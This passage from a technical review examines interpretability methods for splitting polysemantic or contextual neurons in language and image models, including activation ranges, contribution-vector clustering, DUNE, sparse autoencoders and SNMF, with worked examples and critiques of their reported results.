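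| Model and dataset | Share of comparisons with under 25% overlap | Share with over 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, encyclopedia articles | 85.90% | 3.76% |
| GPT-2, news topics | 22.94% | 24.35% |
| Llama, encyclopedia articles | 26.75% | 23.67% |
| Llama, emotions | 4.41% | 41.74% |

Of these examples, only BERT fits the description "minimal overlap". BERT and GPT-2 had received extra training to classify these datasets, which tends to separate the classes. Llama had not, so its results are probably a better guide to ordinary language models. The measurements come mainly from the second-to-last layer. In GPT-2, the distributions overlapped substantially in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6 of 12.

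To test whether the ranges affect the model's predictions, Haider and colleagues set each salient coordinate to zero only when its value was within 2.5 standard deviations of the concept's average for that coordinate, and compared this with always setting it to zero. In GPT-2, both interventions lowered accuracy on the targeted news topic by more than 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by about 6 points when they removed only the range, compared with 16 when they removed the whole coordinate. However, the model's confidence in the correct answer for those other topics fell more when they removed only the range (22 points against 16).

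The side effects were much larger in Llama. On encyclopedia articles, accuracy on the untargeted categories fell from 100% to 34% with the range and to 9% with the whole coordinate. The range did much less damage to general language modelling, raising perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 7.9, while the whole coordinate raised it to 12.2.

Targeting the range is therefore more precise, but doesn't tell us much about whether the range belongs to one concept. A range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average includes about 99% of a Gaussian, so removing it was bound to affect the target concept about as much as removing the whole coordinate. The other concepts are unaffected only when their values fall outside the range, so the damage in Llama mostly confirms how much the distributions overlap. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't completely separate the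 concepts. In GPT-2, for example, the news topics are partly separable on coordinate 480 but overlap completely on coordinate 675.

Separate ranges don't necessarily mean separate features either. Suppose a neuron measures how technical a text is. Its activation might average 1 on sports news, 3 on business news and 5 on technology news. Each topic would have its own range, even though the neuron tracks a single property. Some of the paper's examples are compatible with this. On one Llama coordinate, technology stories near the average are about microprocessors, while those near the top of the range also include business themes such as subscription plans. This could reflect two neighboring concepts or a gradual change in one property.

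### A worked example with two contexts

Even if two contexts have different typical strengths, they can be hard to separate when one is rare. Suppose a neuron's values average 2 on English dialogue and 6 on HTTP requests, and both distributions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A cut at 4 is two standard deviations from each average, so it puts about 2.3% of each context on the wrong side. If HTTP requests are much rarer than dialogue, the dialogue values above the cut can still outnumber the HTTP values.

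Now suppose we have 99,000 tokens of dialogue and 1,000 tokens of HTTP requests. About 977 of the HTTP tokens are above the cut, but so are about 2,252 of the dialogue tokens. Only about 30% of the tokens above the cut come from HTTP requests, so a random sample of them would be mostly dialogue.

We could move the cut to about 5.15, where a value is equally likely to come from either context. About 91% of the values above the cut would then come from HTTP requests, but we would miss about 20% of the HTTP tokens, and no single cut avoids this trade-off.

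Contextual neurons are easier to separate by response strength because a context usually lasts for many tokens, so we can average over them. If we average the activations of four neighbouring tokens and they vary independently, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5. A cut at 4 is then four standard deviations from each mean, and about 99.7% of the four-token groups above it come from HTTP requests. The real improvement would be smaller because neighbouring tokens are not independent. As far as I can tell, none of the studies of activation ranges has tried averaging in this way.

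Average activation can't separate two contexts that have the same average. If dialogue and HTTP requests both average 4, an activation of 4 could come from either. There is no obvious reason why training should give them different averages. Different strengths would help later layers tell the contexts apart, but those layers can also use the rest of the residual stream. To separate the contexts, we would have to use other information, such as the text itself or the inputs that drive the neuron.

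Contexts can also be hard to separate by an MLP neuron's activations, because different negative pre-activations may look the same after GELU. It would make more sense to look for ranges in the pre-activations, although differences between negative values would have little effect on the rest of the model.

*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that the meanings of a real MLP neuron don't occupy separate ranges of activation. It summarises the group's earlier studies of the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, which found that the categories of token that activate a neuron overlap across activation levels. The tokens with the very highest activations were somewhat more alike, which fits the usual warning that top examples can make a mixed neuron look as if it has only one meaning. But these studies average each token's activation over all the texts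 it appears in, which removes most of the information about context. They are therefore better evidence about neurons that respond to particular words than about contextual neurons.

### How the choice of embedding affects the answer

*Neuropsychology of AI* (2024) shows that the choice of embedding can affect how similar a neuron's tokens appear. It examined 12,800 neurons in the same two layers. For each neuron, it ranked the 100 tokens with the highest average activations and measured the cosine similarity between each token and the next in the ranking. With GPT-2 XL's own embeddings, the average similarity was 0.38 in the first layer and 0.42 in the second. The study treats values below 0.5 as low and concludes that tokens with similar activations need not have similar meanings. Three other embedding models gave averages between 0.53 and 0.59 for the same pairs.

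These numbers show that a fixed cut-off is unreliable. They don't prove that the conclusion is wrong, because some embedding models give higher similarities to all pairs of texts. It would be better to compare each pair with randomly chosen tokens, using the same embeddings. PRISM makes this kind of comparison by measuring the similarity of random descriptions, but it uses only one embedding model for this score.

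A random baseline still wouldn't ensure that the embeddings group texts by what activates the neuron. For example, the strongest texts for Gibson's Commonwealth English neuron might include articles about London politics, Australian recipes and British hospitals. An embedding model that groups texts mainly by topic would put these in different clusters, and their descriptions would have little in common. PRISM could then report a mixed neuron, even though the texts are all in Commonwealth English. The neuron may well respond to something that has little effect on the embedding, such as spelling.

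Clustering can also hide a real second context. Suppose 990 of a neuron's 1,000 excerpts are in French and ten are HTTP requests. The algorithm might get a better fit by dividing the French texts into five topics and putting the HTTP requests in the nearest cluster. Each description comes from only the 20 strongest excerpts in its cluster, so all five might describe only French text. Sampling equally from different levels of activation would help only if the HTTP requests had unusual activations.

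### Neither approach has been tried on known contextual neurons

None of these experiments includes the French, Go, patent or German neurons, the neuron for Korean and citations, or Gibson's neurons. PRISM and *NeuronScope* studied MLP neurons, some of which may be contextual, but neither chose neurons for being contextual or compared the same token in different contexts. Haider and colleagues studied labels that apply to whole texts, such as news topics, but did not study MLP neurons.

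A useful first test would be to run PRISM on the German neuron, L3N669, using a broad sample of German text. If it returned five German topics and scored the neuron as highly mixed, this would show that a high score can reflect variety within one context rather than polysemanticity. We could also make an artificial mixed neuron by adding the activations of two clean neurons from the same model, such as two programming-language neurons. We would know how much each neuron contributed to the total, so we could measure how often each method assigns an activation to the right context. Varying the relative strength and frequency of the two contributions would show when the methods fail.

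## Can a neuron be split by the inputs that drive it?

If a neuron responds equally strongly to Korean text and HTTP requests, we can't tell from its activation which of the two caused it. But some earlier part of the model must have detected the Korean, and probably a different part detected the HTTP request. Several methods therefore group a neuron's activations by the inputs it received from units one step upstream. This relies on unrelated contexts reaching the neuron through different units.

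### Contribution vectors

A neuron multiplies each entry of its input x by a weight and adds up the products. The contribution vector keeps the products separate:

c = w ⊙ x = (w₁x₁, w₂x₂, …, w_d x_d)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The entries of c sum to w·x, which is the pre-activation without the bias.

Suppose a neuron has three inputs and weights w = (2, 2, 1). The first input is active on Korean text, the second on HTTP requests and the third on both.

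| | Korean token | HTTP token |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Contribution vector c | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Sum of contributions | 3 | 3 |

Both sums are 3, so no cut-off on the neuron's strength could separate the two contexts. But the contribution vectors are clearly different, with a cosine similarity of 1/(√5 · √5) = 0.2.

The inputs themselves have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Multiplying by the weights moves the contexts further apart here because the input they share has the smallest weight. It also removes any input with a weight of zero. For example, if x had a fourth entry for the topic of the text and its weight were zero, the topic would not affect c.

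### Clustering contributions in GPT-2

In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) applied this idea to the neurons of GPT-2 Small, calling the contribution vector a "neuron embedding". Foote ran the model on 10,000 web texts and, for each neuron, kept up to 100 that drove it to at least 75% of its highest known activation. Keeping the first 100 to qualify rather than the strongest 100 should make the texts more varied. For each text, Foote calculated the contribution vector at the token where the neuron was most active.

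The clustering algorithm starts with every text in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It stops when the remaining clusters are more than 0.5 apart in cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. The Korean and HTTP tokens above have a distance of 0.8, so they would stay in separate clusters.

Because the merges form a tree, we can see which clusters are related. One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, and the two that concerned numbers of events were close together in the tree. This helps us distinguish faceted neurons, whose clusters should merge soon after the cut-off, from neurons that respond to unrelated inputs such as Korean and HTTP requests, whose clusters should stay apart for longer.

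Another neuron's common behaviour had almost 50 times as many examples as its rare one. Foote points out that someone reading a list of examples could easily miss the rare behaviour and call the neuron monosemantic. But with at most 100 examples per neuron, the rare behaviour can have only about two, which is very little evidence for a second feature. Like PRISM, the method ignores moderate activations.

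Foote compared clustering contribution vectors with clustering the plain input vectors x. With contribution vectors, the median distance within clusters fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the median distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. I don't find this very convincing, because the clusters and the distances between points both differed between the two methods. A representation that exaggerates small differences could also produce tight, well-separated clusters. A better test would use texts with known contexts and check whether the clusters match them.

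Contribution vectors also have a more basic problem, which is that they depend on the choice of axes. An MLP neuron reads the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary in principle. If we rotate the first two coordinates of our example by 45 degrees, the weights become (0, 2.83, 1), the Korean input becomes (0.71, 0.71, 1) and the HTTP input becomes (−0.71, 0.71, 1). The neuron still computes the same function, and both sums are still 3. But both contribution vectors are now (0, 2, 1), so we can no longer use them to separate the contexts.

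Foote's clusters look sensible, so the coordinates of a real residual stream must carry some useful information about what drives a neuron. But two contexts may have the same contribution vector only because of the choice of axes. One could test how much this choice matters by rotating the stream at random and repeating the clustering.

### Two methods for image classifiers

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, had already clustered the examples that activate a neuron, using the activations of its whole layer instead of the neuron's inputs. They studied a layer with 2,048 channels in the image classifier Inception V3. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and measured the distances between the layer's activations on those images. An algorithm like Foote's, with an adjustable threshold, determined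 the number of clusters, and k-means assigned the images to them. After removing outliers, they averaged the activations in each cluster to get a "concept vector", a direction in the layer's activation space.

Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a direction for each. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes. Depending on the threshold, the method either kept these together or divided them into general underwater scenes and scuba divers, so the number of concepts is partly the user's choice. In a test with eight people and concepts from eight neurons, participants always spotted the image that came from a different concept, and they agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time.

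The method can lose rare features. Neuron 35 also had three images with a net-like pattern, which formed their own cluster, but O'Mahony and colleagues dropped it because it had fewer than five images. A cluster that small might represent the second context we are looking for.

Dreyer's method, PURE, clusters contributions instead. For each of a neuron's top 100 images, it multiplies the activation of every unit in the layer below by the rate at which the neuron's activation changes with that unit. If the neuron is active, has a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged) and takes its input directly from the layer below, this rate is the weight, so the contribution vector is w ⊙ x. K-means divides the images' vectors into two clusters, each of which becomes a "virtual neuron", and PURE assigns any new image to the nearer cluster.

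Dreyer tested this on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet image classifiers. One neuron responded to both lipstick and boars. To measure how well the clusters separated different kinds of image, Dreyer cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP, a model that gives similar vectors to similar images. PURE separated the crops better than clustering the whole layer's activations, and nearly as well as clustering the crops with a separate image model. The same trend held with three, four or five clusters.

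The likely reason is that a layer's activations reflect everything in an image. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, and some of the images that activated it also contained aeroplanes or boats. These objects changed the layer's activations but had little to do with why the neuron was active. A French neuron should have the same problem. Its layer's activations would probably differ between recipes and court judgments, while the contributions might be similar if the neuron responds to the same evidence of French in both.

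Like PRISM, PURE fixes the number of clusters in advance, so it can divide a neuron that we already believe is mixed but can't determine whether the neuron is mixed. Dreyer also used CLIP in place of human judgement and left tests with people to future work.

### Dividing the weights with DUNE

PURE doesn't change the model, so a virtual neuron is only a label for an activation. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) turns the clusters into subunits, each with its own weights.

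The method first collects the strongest activations of one unit. In the main experiment, these came from 400,000 image patches, about the top 16% of a sample containing two random patches from each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. This is a much wider range than the top 100 images.

Next, the method calculates the contribution vector for each patch and scales it to length 1, so that the clusters depend on which inputs contribute, not on their total contribution. HDBSCAN, which *NeuronScope* also uses, then groups the vectors and can leave out ambiguous ones. If it finds only one cluster, the method does not split the unit. The method then averages the vectors in each cluster, giving more weight to those that clearly belong. In our example, the averages are (0.89, 0, 0.45) for Korean and (0, 0.89, 0.45) for HTTP requests.

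The third step divides each weight among the subunits. For each input, the method compares the sizes of the corresponding entries in the cluster averages. If one cluster's entry is clearly larger than the others, its subunit gets the whole weight. If several clusters' entries are clearly larger than the rest, their subunits share the weight equally. If no entries stand out, all the subunits share it. An entry is clearly larger than another if it is still larger after being multiplied by a margin ρ between 0.05 and 1. The method tries 20 values of ρ for each unit and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most strongly to its own cluster relative to the others.

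The Korean subunit therefore gets the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the HTTP subunit gets (0, 2, 0.5). They give 2.5 and 0.5 on the Korean token, and 0.5 and 2.5 on the HTTP token. The total is still 3 on both tokens, but now we can see which context is responsible for most of it.

The method also divides the bias, in proportion to each subunit's average share of the weights. Suppose the bias is −2. The Korean subunit has all of the first weight, none of the second and half of the third, for an average of one half, so each subunit gets a bias of −1. On the Korean token, the subunits' values are now 1.5 and −0.5.

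Finally, the method adds the subunits together. The order matters if the neuron has a ReLU:

- Adding first gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the ReLU leaves this at 1, the same as the original neuron.
- Applying the ReLU to each subunit first gives 1.5 + 0 = 1.5, which is wrong.

The sum must therefore come before the nonlinearity, so the method divides the pre-activation exactly. The activation itself remains hard to divide, as with Gibson's word scores.

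### How coherent the subunits are

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on DINOv2, an image model, and compared it with other methods, including sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the activations only approximately. They used two main scores for monosemanticity. The C-Score measures how similar the model's own representations of a unit's top 100 images are to each other. SIM@1 is a correlation, multiplied by 100, that measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on all test images, including those that activate it weakly.

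They also measured faithfulness, meaning how well each method preserves the original model. They used two measures: R², the share of the variance in the layer's activations that the method reproduces, and the model's accuracy at classifying images afterwards.

| Method | C-Score | SIM@1 | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
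| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% | 84.3% |

The subunits are clearly more coherent than the original units. DUNE's lead over the Archetypal autoencoder on SIM@1 is small, though, given that DUNE's score varied by about 0.85 between samples of the data. In a separate test, three vision-language models judged which of two units had the more coherent images. DUNE won 67% of its comparisons, second to semi-NMF, a matrix factorisation method, which won 78%.

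Even the best SIM@1 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.34. That explains about 12% of the variance, so a single concept leaves most of a typical subunit's behaviour unexplained. Some of the shortfall may come from the separate model that estimates whether a concept is present. The improvement also varied between models. In ConvNeXtV2, another image model, DUNE raised SIM@1 only from 18.2 to 18.5, while the four autoencoders tested there scored between 19 and 33.

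Bağcı and colleagues then changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Dividing the weights at random gave a C-Score of 35.7 and a SIM@1 of 13.4, so having more units isn't enough to explain the improvement. Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means lowered the C-Score to 52.7 but slightly raised SIM@1, to 35.6. Clustering the layer's activations instead of the contributions gave a C-Score of about 80, but a SIM@1 of only 26 or 27. The high C-Score is expected because the C-Score measures similarity in the same space that produced those clusters.

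The margin ρ mattered less. In a smaller version of the experiment, using the same ρ for all units gave C-Scores between 62 and 65 for every value up to 0.95, compared with 63 when ρ was chosen automatically. The score fell to 50 at ρ = 1, which assigns a whole weight to the leading subunit, however small its lead.

The steering test is better evidence that the subunits are useful. Bağcı and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, and tried to remove one object from a description without losing the others. To remove a cake, they asked the model whether the image contained one and estimated how much each subunit favoured "Yes" over "No". They then suppressed the subunits that favoured it most. They did this for 2,955 pairs of an image and an object. These are the results for settings that removed the target about equally often:

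| Units suppressed | Target removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 55% | 41% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 53% | 60% |
| DUNE | 54% | 67% |

The subunits allow more precise changes than the original units, although the new descriptions still lost a third of the other objects.

### An exact sum doesn't make the parts real

The perfect R² shows that DUNE's method loses nothing, but not that it has found the neuron's true components, because every division of the weights that adds up to the original is equally exact. If we gave both subunits in our example the weights (1, 1, 0.5), their sum would always be correct, but each would respond equally to Korean and HTTP requests. DUNE's random divisions are also exact, and their C-Score was no better than that of the original units. Any evidence that the parts are features therefore has to come from tests like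 the steering experiment.

The assumption about upstream units can also fail when two unrelated contexts arrive through the same unit. If a neuron in an earlier layer already mixes Korean and HTTP requests and passes on a single signal, the contribution vectors will be the same for both. The method would then find one cluster, just as it would for a monosemantic neuron. Dreyer and Bağcı and colleagues look only at the layer immediately below, so they could miss any earlier mixing.

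Conversely, one feature may reach a neuron through several inputs. Gibson's Commonwealth English neuron responds to British spellings and to British names and institutions. If these reached a neuron through different inputs, the method could split it, even though most people would say it detects one kind of text. The split would be a mistake if "one feature" means one kind of text, but not if it means one upstream computation.

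### What happens in text models

The one test on text besides Foote's work on GPT-2 is by Bağcı and colleagues, who applied DUNE unchanged to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. They split coordinates of the MLP layer's output rather than MLP neurons. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations of all the neurons in the layer. This makes the contribution vectors easier to interpret, because the inputs are individual neurons, whose axes are not arbitrary. It also means the coordinates were probably very mixed to begin with. DUNE divided each into about 26 subunits on average.

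The tests included AutoInterp, which checks whether a description of a unit predicts when the unit is active on new text, and Simulation, which checks whether the description predicts how strongly it is active. A third test, Intruder, checks whether a language model can pick out the one passage that doesn't belong with four that activate the unit. Guessing would score about 20%.

| Gemma 3 270M, layer 16 | AutoInterp | Intruder | Simulation |
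|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 62.1 | 20.3 | 1.5 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 80.7 | 27.8 | 7.0 |
| DUNE | 75.9 | 20.8 | 8.3 |

DUNE improved AutoInterp and Simulation scores, but its Intruder score was close to chance. The results depend heavily on the threshold for counting a unit as active, and the subunits look much cleaner at strong activations than at weak ones. The standard AutoInterp test treats a unit as active above 1% of its maximum. When Bağcı and colleagues raised this threshold to 25%, DUNE's AutoInterp score rose to 85.5, the highest of any method. With a threshold of 75%, its Intruder score rose to 38.3, though the BatchTopK autoencoder reached 42.6.

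Some subunits seem to track kinds of text. Unit 139 responded to web styling and conversational prose, among other things. Descriptions of its subunits include discussions of the Middle East, biology, HTML and CSS code, and font styles in web design. The code and font-style subunits could well encode the same feature. Bağcı and colleagues described only eight of this unit's 24 subunits, and they didn't compare the same token in different contexts, so we can't tell how many of the subunits are contextual.

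### What would change for a contextual neuron

Much of a contextual neuron's evidence comes from earlier tokens. Attention adds this evidence together before it reaches the neuron, so w ⊙ x shows which residual stream coordinates drove the neuron, but not which words or attention heads did. Bağcı and colleagues leave attention to future work. They could still divide the neuron's input weights exactly, but the result would depend on the axes of the residual stream.

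We could instead give the contribution vector one entry for each attention head and earlier word. Each entry would be the head's attention to that word, multiplied by how much the head's output for the word raises or lowers the neuron's pre-activation. These entries would be similar to Gibson's word scores, but for a particular text. Together with entries for the current token and earlier MLP layers, they would still add up to the pre-activation without the bias, apart from constant terms. They also would not change if we rotated the residual stream.

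The difficulty is choosing how finely to divide the contributions. Suppose two French passages each have 50 different words that contribute equally, but only ten words appear in both. Their cosine similarity is 10/50 = 0.2, the same as between Korean and HTTP requests in our example. If we instead add up the contributions of all words for each head, Korean and HTTP requests may look alike because the same heads carry both. To be useful, the method would probably need to group related words first, for instance by how often they occur in the same texts.

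The choice of examples would also have to change. A contextual neuron can stay active for hundreds of tokens, so many of its strongest activations may come from one long document, and these could form a dense cluster just because they share that document. Taking one contribution vector per passage would avoid this. Foote used only the neuron's most active token, but averaging the vectors over the passage fits a contextual neuron better. Foote also suggests combining several tokens in future work.

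The artificial mixed neuron suggested above for PRISM would also be a good first test here, if we made it by adding the input weights of two clean programming-language neurons from the same layer instead of their activations. The correct split would then be the two original sets of weights. DUNE would often fail to recover them, because it gives each subunit a fraction, between zero and one, of each combined weight. If the original weights for an input were 3 and −1, the combined weight would be 2, so each subunit's weight would have to be between 0 and 2. The subunits might still separate the two languages well, so we should measure both how well their weights match the originals and how closely each subunit follows its original neuron's pre-activation.

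## Can a dictionary of directions separate what a neuron mixes?

DUNE looks for a neuron's contexts using only the inputs to that neuron. Other methods use the whole layer, describing its activations with a learned set of directions called a dictionary. If a neuron is equally active on Korean text and HTTP requests, some of its neighbours probably aren't, so the pattern across the layer can reveal which context is present.

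### A neuron's share of each latent

The most common method is the sparse autoencoder, which has an encoder and a decoder. Let x be the activations of all the neurons in an MLP layer on one token. The encoder computes how strongly each latent i is active:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·(x − b) + c_i)

Here e_i is the latent's vector of input weights, c_i is its bias, and b is a second bias that the decoder also uses. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

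x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d_i is a latent's direction, with one entry per neuron. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases with each latent's activation, so most latents stay at zero on any given token. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every f_i and lengthening every d_i. A newer version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents.

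To get back to a single neuron, we write the directions as the columns of a table D, with one row per neuron. Row n gives

x_n ≈ b_n + f₁D_(n,1) + f₂D_(n,2) + … + f_m D_(n,m)

The terms f_i·D_(n,i) are candidate sub-latents of neuron n. For an invented neuron, suppose b_n is 0.2 and only two latents matter, a Korean one with D = 0.5 and an HTTP one with D = 0.4:

| | Korean token | HTTP token | Korean word inside an HTTP request |
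|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Korean term | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| HTTP term | 0 | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Actual activation | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Leftover error | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The sum is the same for the first two tokens, but the terms differ because the encoder reads the whole layer. In the last column, the method divides the activation itself between two contexts, while DUNE can divide only the pre-activation. The method's drawback is that it leaves some error.

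The entries of D can be negative. A negative term only cancels part of the bias or of another latent's term. It doesn't mean that the neuron responds negatively to a context, since the activation of a neuron with a ReLU never goes below zero.

The loss also sums errors over the whole layer, so an autoencoder that reconstructs 90% of a layer's variance may do much worse on a neuron with small activations. Anyone who wants to interpret one row of D should first check how well that row predicts its neuron.

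### Script latents and their closest neurons

Bricken and colleagues demonstrated this method early on, using a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, including the one that mixes Korean text with citations. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely.

One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% at high activations and 25% when the latent is barely active. The latent is also inactive on some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent is active.

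Bricken and colleagues then looked for the neuron whose activations were most correlated with the latent's. They did the same for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. For each context, they also built a simple detector from the characters in the text:

| Context | Correlation between latent and detector | What the closest neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
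| Arabic script | 0.74 | Many non-English languages, with Arabic a small share |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | The same neuron as for Arabic |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | Mostly other text |
| Base64 | 0.38 | Base64, but also code, HTML labels and parts of URLs |

The figure for base64 is low partly because the detector also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. No neuron comes close to being an Arabic neuron. Only one of the 512 has any Arabic in its top 20 examples, and only in one example. In the Arabic latent's direction, the entries for 27 neurons have an absolute value of at least 0.1, and the three largest by absolute value are negative.

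Bricken and colleagues chose these four contexts because they are easy to detect, but latents were also more interpretable than neurons in a broader comparison. A member of the team rated the interpretability of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from every level of activation. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

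All these comparisons go from a latent to a neuron. To separate the neuron that mixes Korean and citations, we would start from the neuron and read along its row of D, which the four case studies don't do. The row could be ambiguous, though. For example, the row of the neuron closest to both the Arabic and Hebrew latents might contain separate terms for Arabic, Hebrew, Russian and Korean. Those terms would fit a neuron that mixes several languages and a neuron with the single feature "not in English" equally well, because the dictionary would have a latent for each language in either case.

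### Building features from groups of neurons

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) learns a dictionary without an encoder. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to MLP activations, in work published at the ACL conference in 2026. They put the activations in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and look for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

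A ≈ ZY

Each of the k columns of Z is a feature, defined by a group of neurons that tend to be active together. Each entry of Y is the strength of one feature on one token and cannot be negative. Features are therefore never subtracted, although a feature can still lower some neurons' activations. Row n of Z plays the same role as row n of D, so neuron n's activation on token j is approximately the sum of Z_(n,i)·Y_(i,j) over the features i.

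The algorithm starts from random tables and repeats three steps:

1. With Y fixed, it solves for the Z that minimises the squared error.
2. With Z fixed, it multiplies each entry of Y by a factor that reduces the error and is never negative.
3. In each column of Z, it keeps only a chosen percentage of the entries, those largest in size, and sets the rest to zero.

Y has a column for every token, so we can look up which tokens produced a feature. For a contextual neuron, this would give a list of passages for each of its terms.

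Shafran and colleagues tested SNMF on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with k between 100 and 400. A language model described each feature from the texts where that feature was strongest, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features were more similar to the activations on the fitting sentences than to those on the neutral ones. SNMF did about as well as large public autoencoders trained on the MLP layers' outputs, and better than autoencoders of the same size trained on the same activations as SNMF. The test is easy to pass, however, because even a slight difference in similarity is enough.

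The causal test amplified one feature while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the feature's description. SNMF beat the autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on neutral sentences from those on sentences about a concept. But the combined scores were low, averaging between 0.10 and 0.45 in five layers of Llama. In later layers, the descriptions came from the tokens that each feature directly promotes. A good score there shows that amplifying the feature affects longer text as expected, but not that this effect matches the contexts that activate the feature.

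In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Wednesday's own neurons raised the logit of "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered that of every other day by at least 2.7. A core neuron's row has a term for each of the seven features, but "day of the week" describes them all. So the number of terms in a neuron's row is a poor measure of how many unrelated things the neuron responds to.

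So far, SNMF has used far fewer features than a layer has neurons. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, so a dictionary of 400 features is a coarse summary of the layer and may miss a neuron's rarer contexts. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that systematic large-scale comparisons with sparse autoencoders are still limited.

### What the leftover error may contain

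A dictionary leaves out part of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer normally provides. With 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. They warn against overinterpreting such percentages, because each further gain may require many more latents.

The leftover error contains information that the model uses. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, which explained 86% of the variance. Putting the rebuilt activations into the model changed its predictions about three times as much as adding random errors of the same size.

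Claflin's explanation is that activations encode how features combine as well as which features are present. To test this, Claflin added a component that uses combinations of latents to improve the reconstruction of the activations. Training the component and the autoencoder together cut the reconstruction error by 41% and roughly halved the distortion of the model's predictions. But in an earlier version, which added the component after the autoencoder was trained, 95.5% of the correction came from the component's linear part. Claflin accepts that a much larger ordinary autoencoder might learn some of this. The results come from one layer of one model and are better evidence that the dictionary was incomplete than that features interact in a special way.

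The part of a neuron's activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct may be the part we are looking for. A context that occurs in one passage in 100,000 contributes almost nothing to the average error, so training is unlikely to give it a latent. The neuron's response to that context would then appear only as leftover error.

### Latents that are mixed, split or work together

Latents are useful for separating a neuron's meanings only if they mix fewer meanings than the neuron does. Bricken and colleagues don't think their latents are completely monosemantic, and suspect that some mixing is hidden at low activations. A latent whose direction differs slightly from the true feature's would behave this way, responding reliably to strong examples of the feature and erratically to weak ones.

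Latents can also be combinations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 latents. This autoencoder represented each latent as a combination of about four "meta-latents", which were more basic and also interpretable. A single term in a neuron's row may therefore not be the smallest meaningful part. The latents need not be polysemantic, though, because a combination of related properties can still be one sensible feature.

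The number of terms also depends on dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. Of the three, one responded more to letters and another to digits. The third seemed arbitrary until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. This supports their view that splitting can uncover real distinctions and that small dictionaries summarize a more detailed set of features. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found that larger dictionaries contain both new latents and latents that repeat information from smaller ones, so a larger dictionary isn't simply a more complete list.

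Splitting is a particular problem for contextual neurons. Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents for a whole context tend to split into latents for particular tokens within it. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different kinds of text. A dictionary could therefore split a neuron that encodes only French into separate latents for French articles, verbs and punctuation, making the neuron look more mixed as the dictionary grows.

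One remedy is to merge related terms. Shafran and colleagues reapplied SNMF to the features it had produced, using a smaller k each time, and this merged features for JavaScript and Python into one for programming. As with Foote's clusters, related terms should merge first, but someone still has to decide when to stop merging.

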